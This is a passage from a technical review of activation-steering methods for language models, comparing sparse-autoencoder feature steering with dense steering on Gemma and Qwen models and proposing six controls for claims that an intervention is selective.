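Producing more behaviour with a smaller perturbation is a matter of efficiency, and an efficient intervention can still do a lot of damage. The experiments on adding refusals to Gemma-2-9B show this well. Without steering, the model complied with 91% of the harmful requests in the test. This is what it took to bring compliance down to 30%:

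| Method | Perturbation needed | Loss on GSM8K | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense steering | 0.30 | 3 points | 1 point |
| Amplifying SAE features | 0.24 | 19 points | 6 points |

The SAE method needed the smaller perturbation but did six times as much damage on both tests. Stronger amplification reduced compliance to almost zero, but it also cut GSM8K accuracy from 70% to 4%. Dense steering at the same perturbation left accuracy at 68%.

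*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) explains that the length of an activation change can mislead because it weights every direction equally, although models are more sensitive to some directions than others. The paper instead measures the expected shift towards directions that the intervention doesn't target. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this measure had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy across six benchmarks.

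A more direct test of localization is to compare how well a model keeps its other abilities when two methods produce the target behaviour equally often. Luo and colleagues compared an SAE method with dense steering at every layer of Gemma-2-9B in this way, in the experiments that did not add refusals. When both methods produced the target behaviour about 15% of the time, the model scored 0.6 points higher on MMLU and 2 points higher on GSM8K with the SAE than with dense steering. At about 20%, it scored 2.2 and 4.7 points lower with the SAE, so neither method had a consistent advantage.

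Luo and colleagues conclude that sparse features are better for removing a behaviour and dense steering for adding one. On Gemma-2-9B, however, dense steering did better at both once the removal tests applied it at the same layer as the SAE. This doesn't show that dense steering is better than SAE methods in general, since the SAE method CC-Delta slightly outperformed it on the same model.

#### What the other checks caught

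Switching off 1,600 randomly chosen features in Gemma-2-9B produced almost none of the target behaviour but cut GSM8K accuracy from 70% to 38%. MMLU accuracy fell by only about a point. Many of the steering papers discussed earlier rely on MMLU to detect damage, but it can evidently miss a severe loss of step-by-step reasoning.

The second classifier mattered most on Gemma-2-2B. At the strongest SAE setting in the matched comparison, the first classifier detected the target behaviour in 47.7% of outputs and the second in 0.8%. With a dense intervention, the figures were 42.3% and 36.3%. The SAE outputs apparently triggered the first classifier without exhibiting the behaviour. At equal perturbation, GSM8K accuracy was also 44 to 50 points lower with SAE steering than with dense steering, so an SAE method that looks harmless on a larger model may badly degrade a small one.

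The coherence checks became important at high strengths. With the largest set of features on Gemma-2-9B, only 31% of outputs were coherent. One person read 30 outputs that the classifier had flagged but the coherence checks had rejected, and all 30 were degenerate text. Of 30 SAE outputs that passed both checks at a lower strength, 25 showed the behaviour. This check was small, but it supports leaving incoherent text out of the count.

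### Six tests of control

*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026, accepted at NeurIPS) tests what an intervention can do besides change the output once. The method chooses at most eight sites. A site is an attention head at one token or the whole output of a layer or one of its parts, so it can contain thousands of units. At each chosen site, the method adds a direction multiplied by a fitted strength.

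Two greedy algorithms choose the sites, adding one at a time. Driver-OMP picks the site that best accounts for the remaining change, then refits all the strengths. Coverage-Driver picks the site that adds the most movement toward the requested change across prompts, not counting any movement beyond what was requested. "Coverage" here means how fully the selected sites serve the different prompts, not the coverage of a gate.

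If q is the list of requested output changes for all prompts and F is the list of changes achieved, the remaining error is

‖q − F‖ / ‖q‖

An error of 0 means every prompt reached its target, and doing nothing gives an error of 1. Suppose two prompts should change by 2 and 1, but change by 1.5 and 1. The error is 0.5/2.24 = 0.22, which is within Zhang's limit of 0.4.

Zhang makes two versions of each multiple-choice MMLU question, one in the original order and one with the correct option and a wrong option swapped. The intervention runs on the swapped version and is meant to make the model favour the letter that was correct in the original. The steering direction is the difference between the activations on the two versions, either for the test question itself or averaged over training questions. Only the averaged direction could be used on a new question without first making both versions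 of it.

The table shows Coverage-Driver's results on humanities questions, using Qwen3-4B and eight random splits of the data:

| Test | What counts as a pass | Question's own direction | Averaged direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Remaining error is at most 0.4 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Signed reversal | The opposite push moves the output from the target most of the way back to the source | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
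| Dose response | Progress rises almost steadily with strength | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Feedback control | Adjusting only the overall strength reaches a requested average output | 46 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Off-target preservation | Average KL divergence on 32 other questions is at most 0.001 | 0 of 8 | Not tested |

In each feedback column, six of the hits were within tolerance before any steering. The sixth test, held-out reuse, checks which parts of the intervention still work on new questions.

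#### Reusing the sites or the whole intervention

In the reuse experiment, Driver-OMP chose sites on 16 questions, and Zhang tested them on 16 others. When Zhang kept the sites but used the new questions' own directions and refitted the strengths to their targets, the intervention recovered 99% of the average requested change. It recovered about 2% when the directions and strengths were frozen too.

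The 99% figure is weak evidence about the choice of sites. Randomly chosen sites recovered about 75% on average under the same refitting, though the results varied widely. The directions already contain most of the answer. If one of the sites is the last layer's residual stream at the final token, adding the full difference between the two versions guarantees a good fit, because it gives the model exactly the final state it would have had on the original question.

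The 2% figure probably reflects the task as much as the method. Reaching the target may require shifting the output from option B to option C on one question and from C to B on another, so averaging the two directions cancels most of each. The dose tests fit this explanation. On science and technology questions, the averaged direction steadily moved the output towards the target in four splits and away from it in the other four, whichever method had chosen the sites.

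A shared direction makes more sense for sentiment, where every prompt should become more positive. On GPT-2 small, frozen Coverage-Driver interventions recovered 94% of the average requested change but failed the reachability test in every split, with an average error of 0.75. Both can be true because overshooting on one prompt can offset undershooting on another. If two prompts should each rise by 1, but one rises by 2 and the other doesn't move, the average change is right but the error is 1, the same as with no intervention.

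#### Preserving other behaviour

To measure off-target changes, Zhang used the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after each intervention, on a fixed set of 32 MMLU questions. If there were only two possible tokens and the model originally gave each a probability of 50%, a KL divergence of 0.001 would correspond to a shift to about 52% and 48%, 0.1 to about 71% and 29%, and 0.5 to about 90% and 10%.

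| Task | Average KL, depending on how sites were chosen | Splits meeting the 0.001 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.11–0.58 | None |
| Sentiment | 0.006–0.012 | None |
| Refusal | 0.001–0.009 | 4 of 8 with Driver-OMP, none with the others |

The refusal interventions came closest to preserving other behaviour, but they missed their target in every split. The remaining error was between 77% and 93% of the requested change, even though progress rose steadily with strength in all 48 dose curves. Steering a single attention head, used as a reference, gave an average KL of less than one millionth and reached no requested value that the model hadn't already met without steering.

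A large off-target effect is expected in the multiple-choice experiment, because the off-target set consists of MMLU questions, the same kind of input the intervention is meant to change, and the intervention pushes each question along its own swap direction. The sentiment interventions are a better test of side effects, since MMLU questions have little to do with making a sentence more positive.

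Whether those interventions pass depends on the limit. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) cites a limit of 0.1 from earlier work on refusal, a hundred times looser than Zhang's. At that limit, the sentiment interventions would pass comfortably, but the multiple-choice ones would still fail on average. The same paper reports a steering vector that changed next-token probabilities by a KL of 0.076 where it acted. It also lowered MMLU accuracy from 42.3% to 40.0%, though that difference could be chance. A random vector of the same size produced a KL of 0.041, so more than half of the change may not have depended on the chosen direction.

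Zhang's formulation includes a penalty for off-target change, but the multiple-choice and refusal experiments did not use it. The results therefore show that choosing few sites doesn't automatically preserve other behaviour, but not that a method designed to preserve it would fail.

The interventions also had no gate that could close on unrelated prompts. Suppose an intervention causes a KL of 0.1 whenever it acts, and a hard prompt gate opens for 1% of unrelated prompts. The average KL across all unrelated prompts falls to 0.001, which just meets the limit, and the other 99% are unaffected. Zhang also reports a stricter rule that every prompt must meet the limit. This intervention would fail that rule if the gate opened for even one unrelated prompt in the test. Sparsity across prompts therefore guarantees one kind of localization, but it doesn't reduce the side effects on a prompt where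 the gate opens.

### Controls for a claim of selective intervention

These failures suggest six controls for anyone claiming that an intervention changes one behaviour and little else:

1. **Report the wanted effect and the off-target change at the same strength.** Otherwise, the single attention head in Zhang's tests would look like a success.
2. **Give the dense baseline the same opportunities.** It should act at the same layers and tokens, and its strength should be tuned just as carefully. The comparison should then hold the wanted effect equal, since equal perturbation can hide large differences in damage. If the claim is about choosing tokens well, the gates also need the same token budget.
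3. **Include a random choice of the same size.** Random units, features, sites or tokens should go through every later step, including any refitting. This shows how much of the result comes from the selection itself.
4. **Check that the outputs are real examples of the behaviour.** They should be coherent, and a second judge that works differently from the first should agree.
5. **Look for damage in several places.** Tests should include multi-step reasoning as well as knowledge, and behaviours that nobody expected to change. For a gated method, they should also include harmless inputs on which the gate opens.
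6. **Freeze the whole intervention before the final test.** The sites, directions, strengths and thresholds should all come from other data. If the method needs information about each test input's correct answer, it should count as a way of studying the model and not as a working control.
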